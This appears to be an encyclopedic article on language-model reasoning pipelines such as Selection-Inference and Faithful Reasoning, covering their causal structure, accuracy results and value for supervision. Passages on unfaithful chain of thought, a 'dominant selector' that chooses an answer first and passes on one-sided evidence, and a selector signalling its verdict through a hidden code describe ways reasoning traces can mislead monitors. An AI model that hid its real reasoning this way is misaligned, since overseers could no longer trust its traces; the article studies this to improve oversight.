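# Fixed reasoning pipelines built from language-model calls, and their value for oversight

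## Language-model calls as steps in a program

A language-model pipeline is a program that sends several requests to a language model and builds some of them from earlier replies. The programmer decides what text goes into each request and what the program does with the reply. Research groups, including DeepMind and Ought, began publishing pipelines for step-by-step reasoning in 2022. They wanted better answers to multi-step problems and a record of the steps that a person could check. How far anyone can rely on that record depends on how the program connects the requests.

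### A call and its prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of the text "The first person to walk on the Moon was", to which a model will most likely respond "Neil Armstrong". A chatbot adds software that puts a preface before the user's question, describing a conversation with a knowledgeable assistant, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. Shanahan stresses the distinction between the model and the system that contains it. A pipeline is such a system, and two pipelines can contain the same model but differ completely in what a person can learn from their output.

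A language-model call is one request to the model, and the prompt is all the text that goes into it, including any instructions, examples and documents. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) has a compact definition, in which a language model is a function

$$f : \Sigma^* \to \mathrm{Distr}(\Sigma^*)$$

Here $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite strings of tokens (words, punctuation marks and other symbols), and $\mathrm{Distr}(\Sigma^*)$ is the set of probability distributions over those strings. A call with prompt $\omega$ returns one random string from the distribution $f(\omega)$. To generate the string, the model repeatedly computes a distribution over the next token given the text so far, samples a token from it, and appends that token to the text, until it samples a stop token. Two calls with the same prompt can therefore return different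 text.

The prompt is the function's only argument, so nothing from one call reaches the next unless the program copies it there. Commercial services mostly work this way. Anthropic describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless, so a program must resend the whole conversation each time, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes its text generation requests the same way. Anthropic also has a trial option that stores the conversation between requests. A programmer who wants to control what each call receives has to leave this option off or start a new conversation for every call.

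Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, complain that a single call hides the assumptions behind an answer and any intermediate steps that led to it. Users therefore cannot verify the answer, and developers cannot find where it went wrong. They are particularly concerned about questions that come with relevant documents. The model may answer from the documents or from information stored in its weights (the network's numerical parameters) during training, and the answer can look the same either way. The stored information may be out of date or biased.

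### Chain of thought and its weak point

The usual remedy is to have the model write out reasoning before it answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples with every step spelled out, followed by the new question. The model is then likely to continue with a similar series of steps and end with an answer. This improves accuracy on reasoning problems, and developers have since trained models to write out reasoning without the examples.

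In chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning and then its answer as one continuous text following the question, so the answer can depend on either the question or the reasoning. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, place chain of thought somewhere between reasoning that produces an answer and a rationalisation of it. They note that the written steps are often wrong even when the final answer is right.

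In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Given 2 × 9 − 19, the network should write the step 18 − 19 and then the answer 96, because −1 and 96 are the same number modulo 97. If someone overwrites the step with 30 − 19, a network using what the paper calls stepwise reasoning changes its answer to 11, because its answer depends only on the written step. A network using skip-step reasoning still answers 96, because its answer depends only on the original problem. When nobody changes the step, both kinds of network write the same thing, so a reader can't tell them apart. The amount of error in the training data determined which kind emerged.

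Larger models also vary in how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered a number or an operator in the reasoning of a small open model, Gemma-2-9B. The final answer went wrong in about 4% of cases on school word problems and about 65% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared 16 more capable models and found that deleting a step seldom changed the answers of general-purpose models but usually changed those of OpenAI's o4-mini, which had been through reasoning training. So whether a chain of thought matters to the answer needs to be measured separately for each model and each kind of task.

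### Calls as building blocks

A programmer can also replace one long output with two calls, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, and choose what goes into the second prompt. Creswell and Shanahan call the general approach "algorithmic prompting". Each call is a computational primitive, a basic operation like addition. The program combines calls as it would any other operations, by sequence (the output of one call goes into the prompt of the next), choice (the program branches on an output) and iteration (it repeats a call until some condition holds).

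In *Language Model Cascades*, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a Twenty Questions program that uses all three, with Google's LaMDA playing both sides. The prompt for "Alice" contains the secret concept, such as "apple". The prompt for "Bob" contains only the rules and the conversation so far. The program calls the two in turn. If Alice's reply mentions the secret concept, ordinary code replaces it with the word "concept" before passing the reply on. The program throws out the game if Bob's output is not a question, and it stops when Bob names the concept or after ten questions. LaMDA solved only 29% of the games, but whatever model is used, Bob's questions can depend on the secret only through Alice's filtered replies.

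Wiring like this is a fixed causal structure: before the run starts, the program already determines which inputs and earlier outputs can influence each call. The length of the run can still vary, as it does here, since the game ends when Bob guesses right. (In some later systems the model itself writes the program, and then the wiring is not known beforehand.)

Systems that reason in separate steps are older than language models. Classical symbolic AI paired a knowledge base, usually written by experts, with an inference engine that applied logical rules to it one at a time. Anyone could read the steps, but somebody had to enter all the knowledge. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, used the grammar of a question about a picture to assemble a network from reusable modules, such as one for recognising dogs and one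 for classifying colours. The specialised modules in work of this sort tended to be brittle and hard to adapt to new subjects. Creswell and colleagues kept the modular idea but replaced each module with a general language model. Engineers had also long built multi-step pipelines for everyday language processing, as Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterated Decomposition*.

### Removing the arrow from question to answer

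Dohan and colleagues also supply the mathematics. A probabilistic program is a program in which some lines draw random values, so that the program as a whole defines a joint probability distribution over everything it draws. A *language model cascade* is a probabilistic program in which some of these random values are strings that come from a language model. The cascade for chain of thought has three variables, a question $Q$, a thought $T$ and an answer $A$, and it factorises as

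$$p(A, T \mid Q) = p(A \mid T, Q)\; p(T \mid Q)$$

Each factor corresponds to one draw from the model, and whatever stands to the right of the bar goes into the prompt. The probability of an answer, whatever the reasoning, is the sum over all possible thoughts:

$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_T p(A \mid T, Q)\; p(T \mid Q)$$

Nobody can add up every possible string, so in practice people use a single likely thought, or sample several and take the commonest answer.

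The first equation rules nothing out. It is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any system that turns a question into a thought and an answer, including one where the thought is idle and $p(A \mid T, Q)$ is simply $p(A \mid Q)$. A restriction appears only when the programmer leaves the question out of the second prompt:

$$p(A, T \mid Q) = p(A \mid T)\; p(T \mid Q)$$

As a diagram, with an arrow wherever one item feeds directly into another, the designs compare like this:

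| Design | What the answer is drawn from | Direct dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | $Q$ | $Q \to A$ |
| Chain of thought | $Q$ and $T$ | $Q \to T$, $T \to A$, $Q \to A$ |
| Separate answer call | $T$ only | $Q \to T$, $T \to A$ |

The last row omits the arrow $Q \to A$, so the question can affect the answer only through the thought. If two questions lead to the same thought, the answer call has the same distribution of answers for both. If the thought were idle here too, so that $p(A \mid T)$ was the same for every $T$, the pipeline would have the same distribution of answers for every question. A pipeline of this shape that answers a varied set of questions correctly must therefore depend on its thoughts to do so.

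That guarantee is real but limited, because the equation does not restrict what $T$ contains. The first call could produce "the answer is 96" with no visible working, and the second could copy it, so the thought would be causally necessary but explain nothing. This is one reason designers also restrict the earlier calls. Selection-Inference, for instance, uses one call to select facts and another to draw a conclusion from them. Cutting the arrow also does not remove what the model learned in training. Every call in the pipeline still depends on the model's weights, which Dohan and colleagues at first include in their probabilities as an extra symbol, $\theta$.

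It is easy to leave in a direct path from the question to the final answer, because in code that path can be a single function argument. Dohan and colleagues wrote Selection-Inference as a cascade in which the inference call receives only the selected facts, but the final answer call receives the question as well as the accumulated conclusions. Creswell and Shanahan drew dependency diagrams for their own later version and several related systems, and only theirs has no direct arrow from question to answer.

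More recent tools make multi-call programs easier to write without making them any more restrictive. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language in which every model call is a sampling step, with loops, conditionals and a formal definition of what a program means. Programs can include an instruction that scores a run as it proceeds, and the system executes the program several times and returns a distribution of weighted outputs. In one example, the program asks for a plan and then for code to compute the *n*th centred hexagonal number. Four of the five runs produced a wrong formula, three of them the same one, so a majority vote would have picked a wrong answer. But another model call had scored each plan and a code checker had scored each program, and the one correct formula received more than 99.9% of the weight. By default, though, each call receives all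 earlier prompts and replies, and a programmer who wants a call to see less has to specify its input by hand.

### Four questions to ask of a pipeline

Reppert and colleagues, who worked at Ought on Elicit, an AI research assistant, noticed that people used the word "process" to mean quite different things. They list four ways the explicit reasoning of such systems can vary, and each can be asked as a useful question about them.

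Reppert and colleagues say that one cannot verify whether the steps in a chain of thought are causally necessary for the answer. If a separate call receives the reasoning and has no other information from which it could solve the task directly, then the reasoning was part of the causal chain. Withholding the wording of the question may not be enough to meet this condition, because the call could make a good guess from a list of multiple-choice options or from a document that happens to state the answer.

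Some steps bring in more material, such as further sections of a long paper. Others use a tool between calls, like a web search, or apply several criteria to the same problem. The type of step affects what a checker has to do. A checker can compare a quotation with its source, but has to think about whether a conclusion follows.

The developer, the end user, the model or a mixture of them may design the arrangement of calls. For example, a developer may provide a set of sub-procedures and let the model pick among them. In Ought's own programs, the developer designed the arrangement and occasionally let the model choose. The more the model chooses, the less anyone can predict before the run what will influence what.

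Developers may arrange model calls into a fixed pipeline to raise accuracy, to follow some ideal of good reasoning, or to make the work easier to supervise. Reppert and colleagues wanted some of each, and they say that their decompositions mostly helped by getting the model to use long texts more effectively. These aims can conflict, because a developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to keep a step that people can follow when a less readable one scores higher.

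The hexagonal-number program shows why all four questions matter. A developer designed it for accuracy. It produces a plan and then code, and anyone can read both. But the call that writes the code receives the original problem as well as the plan, so the program's structure does not guarantee that the code depends on the plan.

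## Selection-Inference: splitting each reasoning step in two

Selection-Inference, a DeepMind system from 2022, splits each reasoning step into two calls. The first selects facts, and the second, which is not given the question, draws a conclusion from them. The program repeats the two calls for a set number of rounds. Surveys still use the system to introduce selection-based reasoning, as *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) does.

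The design responds to language models' difficulty with multi-step reasoning. Creswell and colleagues first tested DeepMind's Gopher models, the largest of which has 280 billion parameters, on a wide range of reasoning tasks (50 according to the 2022 preprint, 46 according to the version published at ICLR in 2023). The models were fairly good at single steps, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, but their accuracy fell when the context included irrelevant facts or the problem needed several steps. On 38 multiple-choice logic tasks, the largest model averaged only 13.6% above chance. A program can help by chaining the steps together, so that the model only has to do one at a time.

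### The loop

Each problem comes with a context that contains everything needed for the answer, usually mixed with irrelevant statements. With $C$ for the context, $q$ for the question and $H$ for the number of rounds, the algorithm is:

```
repeat H times:
    s ← select(C, q)     # picks statements that are already in C
    i ← infer(s)         # receives neither q nor the rest of C
    C ← C ∪ {i}          # the new statement joins the context
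return i
```

The selection and inference functions call the same model with different prompts. The selection prompt has five worked examples, each with a context, a question and a good selection, and then the current context and question. The inference prompt has examples of selections with the conclusion that follows from each, then the current selection and the word "Therefore". The program keeps the first sentence the model writes next as the conclusion. The conclusion from the last step is the answer.

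In the notation of language model cascades, a run factorises as

$$p(s^1, i^1, \dots, s^H, i^H \mid C, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} p(i^t \mid s^t)\; p(s^t \mid C^t, q)$$

where $C^t$ is the context at the start of round $t$. The question appears in every selection factor and in no inference factor, so it can affect a conclusion only through the choice of statements.

### Scoring statements instead of writing them

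The simplest way to select is to let the model write out the statements to use. Creswell and colleagues tried this and found that the model often made facts up. Their chain-of-thought tests had the same problem. In one story, Greg is a white frog, Julius is a frog and Brian is a green rhino. When asked what colour Julius is, the model wrote that Brian is a green frog and concluded that Julius is green. This freedom would defeat the purpose of the design, because the selection call could invent any premise that leads to a convenient answer.

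So the program doesn't let the model write the selection. It takes each statement $x$ in the context, computes how probable the model finds that statement as the next piece of text, and picks the one with the highest score:

$$s_k = \arg\max_{x \in C^t} \sum_{j} \log p(x_j \mid \text{examples},\, C^t,\, q,\, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1},\, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$th token of the statement and $s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}$ are the statements already picked in this round. The program adds the selected statement to the prompt and scores every statement in the context again for the next pick. Ordinary code therefore ensures that every selected statement is copied word for word from the context, however unreliable the model is. But the context also includes conclusions from earlier rounds, which the model wrote freely, so a false conclusion in round one can become a premise in round two.

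One drawback of scoring is that it favours short statements, because each extra token can only lower the sum. Picking statements one at a time also means the program cannot repair a bad first pick, as Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *LAMBADA*. Judging combinations of statements together would avoid this, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the context.

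### The colour of Greg

One kind of test problem asks for the colour of an animal, given the colours of others. Suppose the context has three statements: Brian is a lion, Brian is white, and Greg is a lion. The question is what colour Greg is. Leaving aside the worked examples, which stay the same throughout, the four calls go like this:

| Round | Call | What the call receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
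| 1 | Selection | The three statements and the question | "Brian is a lion", "Brian is white" |
| 1 | Inference | "Brian is a lion. We know that Brian is white. Therefore," | "lions are often white" |
| 2 | Selection | The three statements, "lions are often white", and the question | "lions are often white", "Greg is a lion" |
| 2 | Inference | "Lions are often white. We know that Greg is a lion. Therefore," | "Greg is white" |

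Nothing in the first inference call's input shows that the question is about Greg. The second call receives Greg's name, but not the question or the statement about Brian's colour. Anyone reading the record can see that the rule about lions was inferred from a single lion. They could also replace a bad conclusion and rerun the later rounds.

Some of the paper's own traces are less tidy. In a longer version of the story, the first round produces "swans are often gray", which doesn't help answer a question about a lion. The second round produces "lions are often white", and the trace ends there. Creswell and colleagues present this as a recovery from an error. They take the last word of the last conclusion as the answer, so "white" counts as correct even though Greg doesn't appear in any step.

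### Accuracy with the models of 2022

Creswell and colleagues evaluated the system on ten of their tasks. Five come from bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories that each test one skill. The other five come from ProofWriter, where the task is to decide whether a statement is true or false given some artificial facts and rules. The pipeline used a Gopher model with 7 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies in the 2022 preprint:

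| Method | 7B model | 280B model |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the answer directly | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75% | – |
| Chooses among listed answers | 57.31% | 51.45% |

Most of the jump from 2.94% to 58.75% has little to do with reasoning. A directly written answer had to match the correct one exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. Three of the tasks have six possible answers, two have four and the ProofWriter tasks have two, so random guessing among the options would score about 35%. The plain 7B model did far worse than that when it had to write the answer, and nearly as well as the pipeline when it chose from the options. In the 2023 version, the plain model's multiple-choice score is 59.21%, slightly above the pipeline's 58.75%, though the text still describes it as significantly worse.

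Chain of thought is a better comparison, since it also has worked examples to show the expected format. The pipeline leads it by 17 points, but this may partly reflect scoring too. On ProofWriter, the program labels a statement true if one of the pipeline's conclusions matches it, and false otherwise. Creswell and colleagues had removed the problems whose answer is "unknown", so a run that derived nothing useful would still be right whenever the statement was false. The pipeline scored 57.93% on ProofWriter, and chain of thought with the same model scored 15.73%. That is far below chance, which suggests that chain of thought's answers did not default to "false" in the same way. ProofWriter makes up half of the tasks, so the 42-point gap there is enough to account for the whole 17-point lead.

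The ten tasks also provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning. The program ran for the number of rounds that each problem's known difficulty required, which was one round for seven of the ten tasks. Those seven include the animal-colour task, so the two-round Greg trace illustrates the method but doesn't show how the system earned its score on that task. On the ProofWriter problems that needed more rounds, the pipeline's advantage shrank.

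Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, raised accuracy on ProofWriter from 57.93% to 78.95%. Creswell and colleagues trained one copy of the 7B model to select and another to infer, using single steps from ProofWriter's correct proofs. The selection copy output sentence labels, which is faster than scoring and preserves the guarantee against made-up premises. The inference copy passed 99% accuracy after only 300 training steps. The selection copy trained for 40,000 steps and still had trouble with the early choices in long problems, which require planning ahead. Selection was also the main point of failure without fine-tuning.

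### Reruns with later models

The models in these experiments are weak by present standards, and the accuracy advantage disappeared with stronger ones. Kazemi and colleagues reran Selection-Inference on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, and compared it with chain of thought and their own system, LAMBADA. LAMBADA works backwards from the statement to be proved, looking for rules that would establish it. On the hardest ProofWriter problems, which now allowed "unknown" as an answer, LAMBADA's accuracy was 44% higher in relative terms than that of chain of thought and 56% higher than that of Selection-Inference. On PrOntoQA, a similar set of puzzles about fictional characters, the margins were 37% and 113%. Selection-Inference came last on both, and on the hardest PrOntoQA problems it did worse than always giving the most common answer.

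Many of Selection-Inference's failures involved repeated conclusions. Kazemi and colleagues looked at ProofWriter problems where a proof existed but Selection-Inference answered "unknown" after five rounds. All five conclusions were different in only 29% of these problems, and all five were the same in 7%. Later rounds were also less likely to produce a useful conclusion, because the growing context left more statements to choose from. LAMBADA needed 11.8 times fewer calls than Selection-Inference on the deepest problems.

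He and Roy (2025), in *LogicTree*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B on five sets of logic problems. They checked the proofs by hand and counted a proof as correct only if every step leading to the answer was valid. That standard should favour a system designed to produce valid steps. Selection-Inference could run for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it settled the question.

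| Model | Chain of thought | Selection-Inference | LogicTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.2% | 55.8% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 70.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 73.6% | 70.6% | 93.2% |

The original loop helped the weakest model and slightly hurt the other two. According to He and Roy, the problem is that each round starts afresh from the whole context instead of building on the last conclusion, so the selection call fails to continue the line of reasoning. Their LogicTree system extends each new conclusion in turn and discards any that it has already derived. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the first models with reasoning training, reached about 88% without any pipeline, although its working was not visible. By then, a developer who wanted only accuracy had little reason to choose the 2022 loop, so the argument for using it has to be based on the trace it produces.

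### What the trace guarantees

Creswell and colleagues call their traces *causal*, meaning that each step follows from and depends on the one before. The inference call does depend on the selection, because it has nothing else to work from. This is a definite improvement on chain of thought. Jia and Mu note that on easy tasks, a monitor that reads the chain of thought may raise false alarms over errors that don't affect the answer, and may miss shortcuts behind reasoning that looks clean.

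A model can be prevented from answering directly from the question without losing much accuracy, if it is trained to work that way. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a short piece of reasoning and then answer from that reasoning without seeing the question. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, and on average it came within about 3 to 4 points of a version that could still see the question. Corrupting the reasoning also hurt its performance more than that version's. Unlike Selection-Inference, this method does not restrict which premises the reasoning may contain.

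That restriction matters a great deal for made-up facts. Kazemi and colleagues checked 50 ProofWriter problems that chain of thought had answered correctly, and found a correct proof for only 28% of them. Invented facts or rules spoiled 48%, often by providing a shortcut to the right answer. For the original system, two of the paper's authors rated traces for 50 problems from each of the five bAbI tasks:

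| bAbI task | Selected facts in context (chain of thought) | Valid selection (chain of thought / Selection-Inference) | Correct inference (chain of thought / Selection-Inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one supporting fact | 82% | 100% / 100% | 52% / 96% |
| 2: two supporting facts | 68% | 12% / 24% | 16% / 24% |
| 3: three supporting facts | 6% | 4% / 12% | 2% / 2% |
| 15: deduction | 62% | 68% / 100% | 68% / 100% |
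| 16: induction | 42% | 52% / 62% | 52% / 58% |

Selection-Inference can only select facts that are in the context, but this does not ensure that it selects the right ones or that its conclusions follow from them. On task 3, only 12% of its selections were valid and 2% of its inferences were correct.

Even after fine-tuning, the model can draw an invalid conclusion. One ProofWriter trace selects the rule that Erin is white if she is smart and rough, and the facts that Erin is green and rough. It then concludes that Erin is white without any statement that she is smart. Another rule in the context does make her white, so the final answer is correct despite the invalid step. A careful reader can catch this error, which is an advantage of separating the steps.

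The inference call can also add information from the model's training. In a science example, the selected statements are that the sun is a star and that a planet takes one planetary year to orbit its star. The inference call produces the false conclusion that the sun takes one solar year to orbit the Earth, although neither selected statement mentions the Earth. A later round corrects this to say that the Earth orbits the sun.

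### One-sided selection

The selection call receives the context and the question, which is everything needed to solve the problem. It could choose an answer first and then select statements that lead to it. The inference call would then draw the intended conclusion from those statements, and a check of each step would find no error.

In one trace from the paper, Bernhard and Brian are white rhinos, Greg is a green rhino, and the question is what colour another rhino, Julius, is. The selection call picks the statements that Julius is a rhino, Greg is a rhino and Greg is green, and the inference call concludes that Julius is green. The inference call was not given the facts about the two white rhinos, so it could hardly have concluded anything else. Creswell and colleagues give this as an example of transparency, because the trace shows which rhino the answer came from. It does show that,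 but it doesn't explain why the selection call passed over the white rhinos, and someone who read only the trace would not know they existed. The example doesn't prove that the model had decided on green beforehand, because a poor choice of statements would leave the same trace.

Researchers had already found this problem in older text classifiers that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call it a *dominant selector*. Their example is a film review that expresses interest in the history of Iran and disappointment that the film is so short. The selector could reach its verdict from the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", which looks like a sensible reason. They also describe a failure in which the selection works as a code. Zheng, Booth and colleagues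 (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, give a simple case in which the selector reads the whole text, then passes on the first word if its verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative, so the second classifier only has to learn to count the words.

A secret code seems unlikely in Selection-Inference. The classifiers' two parts could be trained together and so might develop one, whereas Selection-Inference uses either a prompted model with no further training or two copies trained separately on correct steps. A code would be possible in principle, since three picks from the rhino story's nine statements allow 729 ordered selections, far more than are needed to signal one of four colours. A dominant selector is more plausible because it needs only a selection call that can already guess the answer, with no cooperation from the inference call. The 7B model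 of 2022 often couldn't guess it, but a model that can solve the whole problem in one go is much more likely to, so this risk probably grows as models improve.

Jia and Mu measure whether the written reasoning drives the answer, and they say explicitly that their experiments leave open whether the reasoning reflects the computation that produced it. The structure of Selection-Inference ensures that the reasoning drives the answer, but does nothing to ensure that it reflects the computation behind it. To catch a one-sided selection, a reader has to compare it with what the selection call left out. That is easy with nine statements, but with a long document it means doing much of the reading that the pipeline was supposed to save.

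LogicTree partly closes the loophole by withholding the hypothesis from the calls that select and infer. One call receives a fact and returns every rule that might apply to it. Another applies one rule at a time. Only a separate verification call compares the results with the hypothesis. In a manual review of LogicTree's failures on ProofWriter, He and Roy found no invented premises, which they attribute to this restriction. The program does use the hypothesis to decide which rules to try first, but through a fixed formula that anyone can read. A rule scores 0.25 points if it shares a subject with the hypothesis, 0.25 if it shares a predicate, and 0.5 if it shares the two as a pair.

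The method requires a specific hypothesis to test and a context divided into facts and rules. An open question, such as what colour Julius is, would have to be split into one hypothesis per colour. The method stops at the first conclusion that confirms or contradicts the hypothesis, so if the evidence conflicts, as it does for the rhinos, the answer could depend on which animal the program processed first.

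## Faithful Reasoning: valid traces, stopping and search

The original Selection-Inference loop ran for a number of rounds set by the experimenters, followed a single line of reasoning, and had no exact definition of a good trace. In August 2022 Creswell and Shanahan published a follow-up that added a definition, a way to decide when to stop, and a way to search among alternative traces. Their system uses four copies of a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. One copy selects statements, one draws inferences, one decides when to stop, and one scores partial traces. They fine-tuned each copy separately, using reference proofs, and did not train the whole pipeline to get final answers right.

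Creswell and Shanahan call reasoning *faithful* if the underlying computation mirrors the definition of logical validity. More often, a trace is called faithful if it shows what produced the answer. Reasoning can meet one definition but not the other, since a flawless proof may have had no influence on the answer and a record full of mistakes may show exactly where the answer came from.

### Connected and valid traces

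The paper has four definitions, which follow textbook logic:

- A *reasoning step* is a pair $\langle s, i \rangle$, where the selection $s$ is a set of statements and the inference $i$ is a single statement.
- A *reasoning trace* is a pair $\langle C, \mathcal{T} \rangle$, where $C$ is the context and $\mathcal{T}$ is a sequence of steps $\langle s_0, i_0 \rangle, \dots, \langle s_n, i_n \rangle$.
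- A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection $s_k$ is either in $C$ or is an earlier inference $i_j$, with $j < k$.
- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and every inference $i_k$ follows logically from its selection $s_k$.

The program keeps traces connected by having the selection model write only sentence labels. In one training example, the question is whether the lion is nice, and the correct output is "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1." Sentence 4 is the rule that the lion is nice if the cow visits it and something visits the cow. The other two are the facts that the lion visits the cow and the cow visits the lion. The program extracts the labels, replaces them with the sentences they refer to, and passes the result to the inference model.

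A short induction shows why this is enough. Let $C_k$ be the set of statements available at step $k$. At the start, $C_0 = C$. Each step adds its own inference and nothing else, so for every $k$

$$C_k = C \cup \{i_0, \dots, i_{k-1}\}$$

A label can only refer to a statement in $C_k$. Every selected statement is therefore either in the original context or an earlier inference, which is the definition of a connected trace. Even a selection model that picked labels at random would produce connected traces.

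If every inference also follows from its selection, a similar induction shows that every inference follows from the original context. The first selection comes entirely from $C$, so $i_0$ follows from $C$. Each later selection contains only statements from $C$ and inferences that already follow from $C$, so the inference drawn from it also follows from $C$. Anyone who accepts the context would then have to accept the last conclusion. But nothing in the program ensures that inferences follow from their selections. Creswell and Shanahan state this as an assumption, and say their design only makes it more likely to hold.

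The earlier trace about Greg the lion is connected but not valid. Its first step generalises from one white lion, Brian, to "lions are often white". Both premises are in the context, so the step is connected, but it isn't a deduction, because Brian could be the only white lion in the world. The second step isn't a deduction either, because "often" means that Greg could be an exception. The trace is still a sensible way to answer that kind of puzzle. The definition of validity only suits problems that deduction can settle.

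The problem is worse when the selected statements are unrelated. The inference model cannot output that nothing follows, so it writes a conclusion anyway. In one example, the question was which type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator. The selection model picked the statements that air around the equator receives direct sunlight and that air masses formed close to the ocean are humid. The inference model concluded that an air mass formed close to the ocean would receive direct sunlight, which doesn't follow, because not every ocean is near the equator. Two more rounds led to the conclusion that this air would be warm. The system then gave the correct answer, "moist and warm", so someone who checked only the quotations and the answer would miss the invalid step.

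Creswell and Shanahan also tested the inference model on its own. Given correct selections from ProofWriter, a dataset of artificial facts and rules, it produced the expected conclusion at least 99.9% of the time. On science questions, 64% of its conclusions matched the reference, as judged by an automatic similarity score. Neither figure covers cases where the selection was bad, as it was in the air-mass error.

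Withholding the question from the inference model removes one cause of invalid steps. EntailmentWriter, an earlier model by Dalvi and colleagues, also refers to premises by label, but it writes the whole proof with the question in view. When asked whether the cat sees the cat, it inferred from "All nice things are young" and "The cow is nice" that the cat is nice. Two more invalid steps brought it to "the cat sees the cat". Although it used acceptable premises, its conclusions moved towards the statement in the question.

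### When to stop, and when not to answer

After every round, a component called the *halter* prompts the model with the question and the newest inference, to check whether the model knows the answer. If the output is "No", the pipeline runs another round. If it is "Yes", a second prompt gives the model the inference and the list of possible answers, without the question, and the model picks the answer that most closely matches the inference. If the pipeline reaches its maximum number of rounds without a "Yes", it returns "Unknown".

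The second prompt contains little information, so that the model has to use the trace instead of what it remembers from training. This doesn't always work. In the air-mass problem, the last inference was only that the air would be warm, which doesn't explain why the halter chose "moist and warm" over "dry and warm". Giving the halter so little information can also lead to wrong answers. In a question about why fanning a fire makes it burn hotter, the trace mentioned that fanning increases the oxygen, but its last inference was that the fire burns more quickly. Seeing only this, the halter picked "provides the energy needed to keep the fire going" instead of the answer about oxygen. Even with perfect reference proofs, the halter got only 88.8% of the science questions right.

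For ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan used a single prompt with both the question and the inference. This version has a direct path from question to answer, which their general diagram leaves out. They argue that the path does no harm because, for every statement the model is asked about, the dataset also contains the opposite statement, so a model that saw only the question would be right half the time.

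The option to return "Unknown" makes the remaining answers more reliable, which is valuable wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer. With the "Unknown" cases excluded, accuracy was nearly perfect on ProofWriter, 87.5% on science questions whose context contained only the facts needed, and 83.7% on science questions with irrelevant facts mixed in.

However, the halter checks whether the latest inference seems to settle the question, not whether the steps behind it are valid. On a question about the function of a tree's trunk, the pipeline combined a statement about trunks with one about cell walls and concluded that the cell wall supports the plant. It then repeated another step about cell walls until it ran out of rounds, and returned "Unknown". The air-mass trace also started from unrelated premises, but the halter accepted it because it happened to reach something that looked like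 an answer.

### Searching among traces

The selection model can pick different statements each time it runs, so one problem has many possible traces. Creswell and Shanahan search them using a *value function*, the fourth fine-tuned model. Its prompt contains the context, the question and the steps so far, followed by "The above reasoning steps are". A trace's score is the log probability the model assigns to "correct" as the next word.

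The search is a beam search, which keeps several partial traces going at once:

1. Starting from an empty trace, the pipeline generates $P$ candidate steps.
2. The value function scores them, and the program keeps the best $B$.
3. The pipeline generates $P$ next steps for each of these, which gives $B \times P$ longer traces.
4. The program again keeps the best $B$, and repeats until every trace it has kept has halted.

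After the first round, each round therefore needs about $B \times P$ selection calls, as many inference calls and as many scoring calls.

Creswell and Shanahan trained the value function using the opening steps of reference proofs as positive examples. For negative examples, they replaced one premise with a random statement from the context and let the inference model draw a conclusion. A step counted as "correct" in training only if it was logically valid and lay on the shortest reference proof. The value function therefore learned to recognise steps that resemble the reference proofs, so its scores are related to validity but don't measure it directly.

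The paper prints the ten highest-scoring ProofWriter traces, and three contain the same kind of invalid step. In one, the rule is that the mouse eats the cow if something green needs the mouse. The trace applies this rule because the dog is green and the bald eagle needs the mouse, but the rule requires a single animal to meet both conditions. All three traces end in the right answer, and the value function gave each a probability of about 99.999% of being correct. Four of the five lowest-scoring traces match the reference proof exactly, including one with a probability of about 0.002%. These traces are extremes, not a random sample, but they suggest that a supervisor who used the scores to decide which traces to check would often check the wrong ones.

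Search also gives the question another way to influence the result, through the value function, which sees the question and determines which inferences are kept. The inference model still doesn't see the question. In one reassuring example, two problems had the same context but opposite questions. The system produced the same trace with the same score for both, and answered both correctly.

### Accuracy with and without the parts

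Creswell and Shanahan compared the pipeline with two ways of using a single model of the same size. In the first, the model writes a proof and then the answer in a single output. In the second, it writes only the proof, and the halter takes the answer from it. The school science questions come from EntailmentBank, which also provides reference proofs. Task 1 has only the relevant facts, and Task 2 adds distracting ones.

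| Method | ProofWriter, all | ProofWriter, five steps | Science, Task 1 | Science, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 53.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| Proof, then answer | 65.4% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| Whole proof + halter | 79.9% | 44.6% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| Whole proof + halter + search | 85.4% | 56.8% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection-Inference + halter | 78.3% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
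| Selection-Inference + halter + search | 88.1% | 63.4% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

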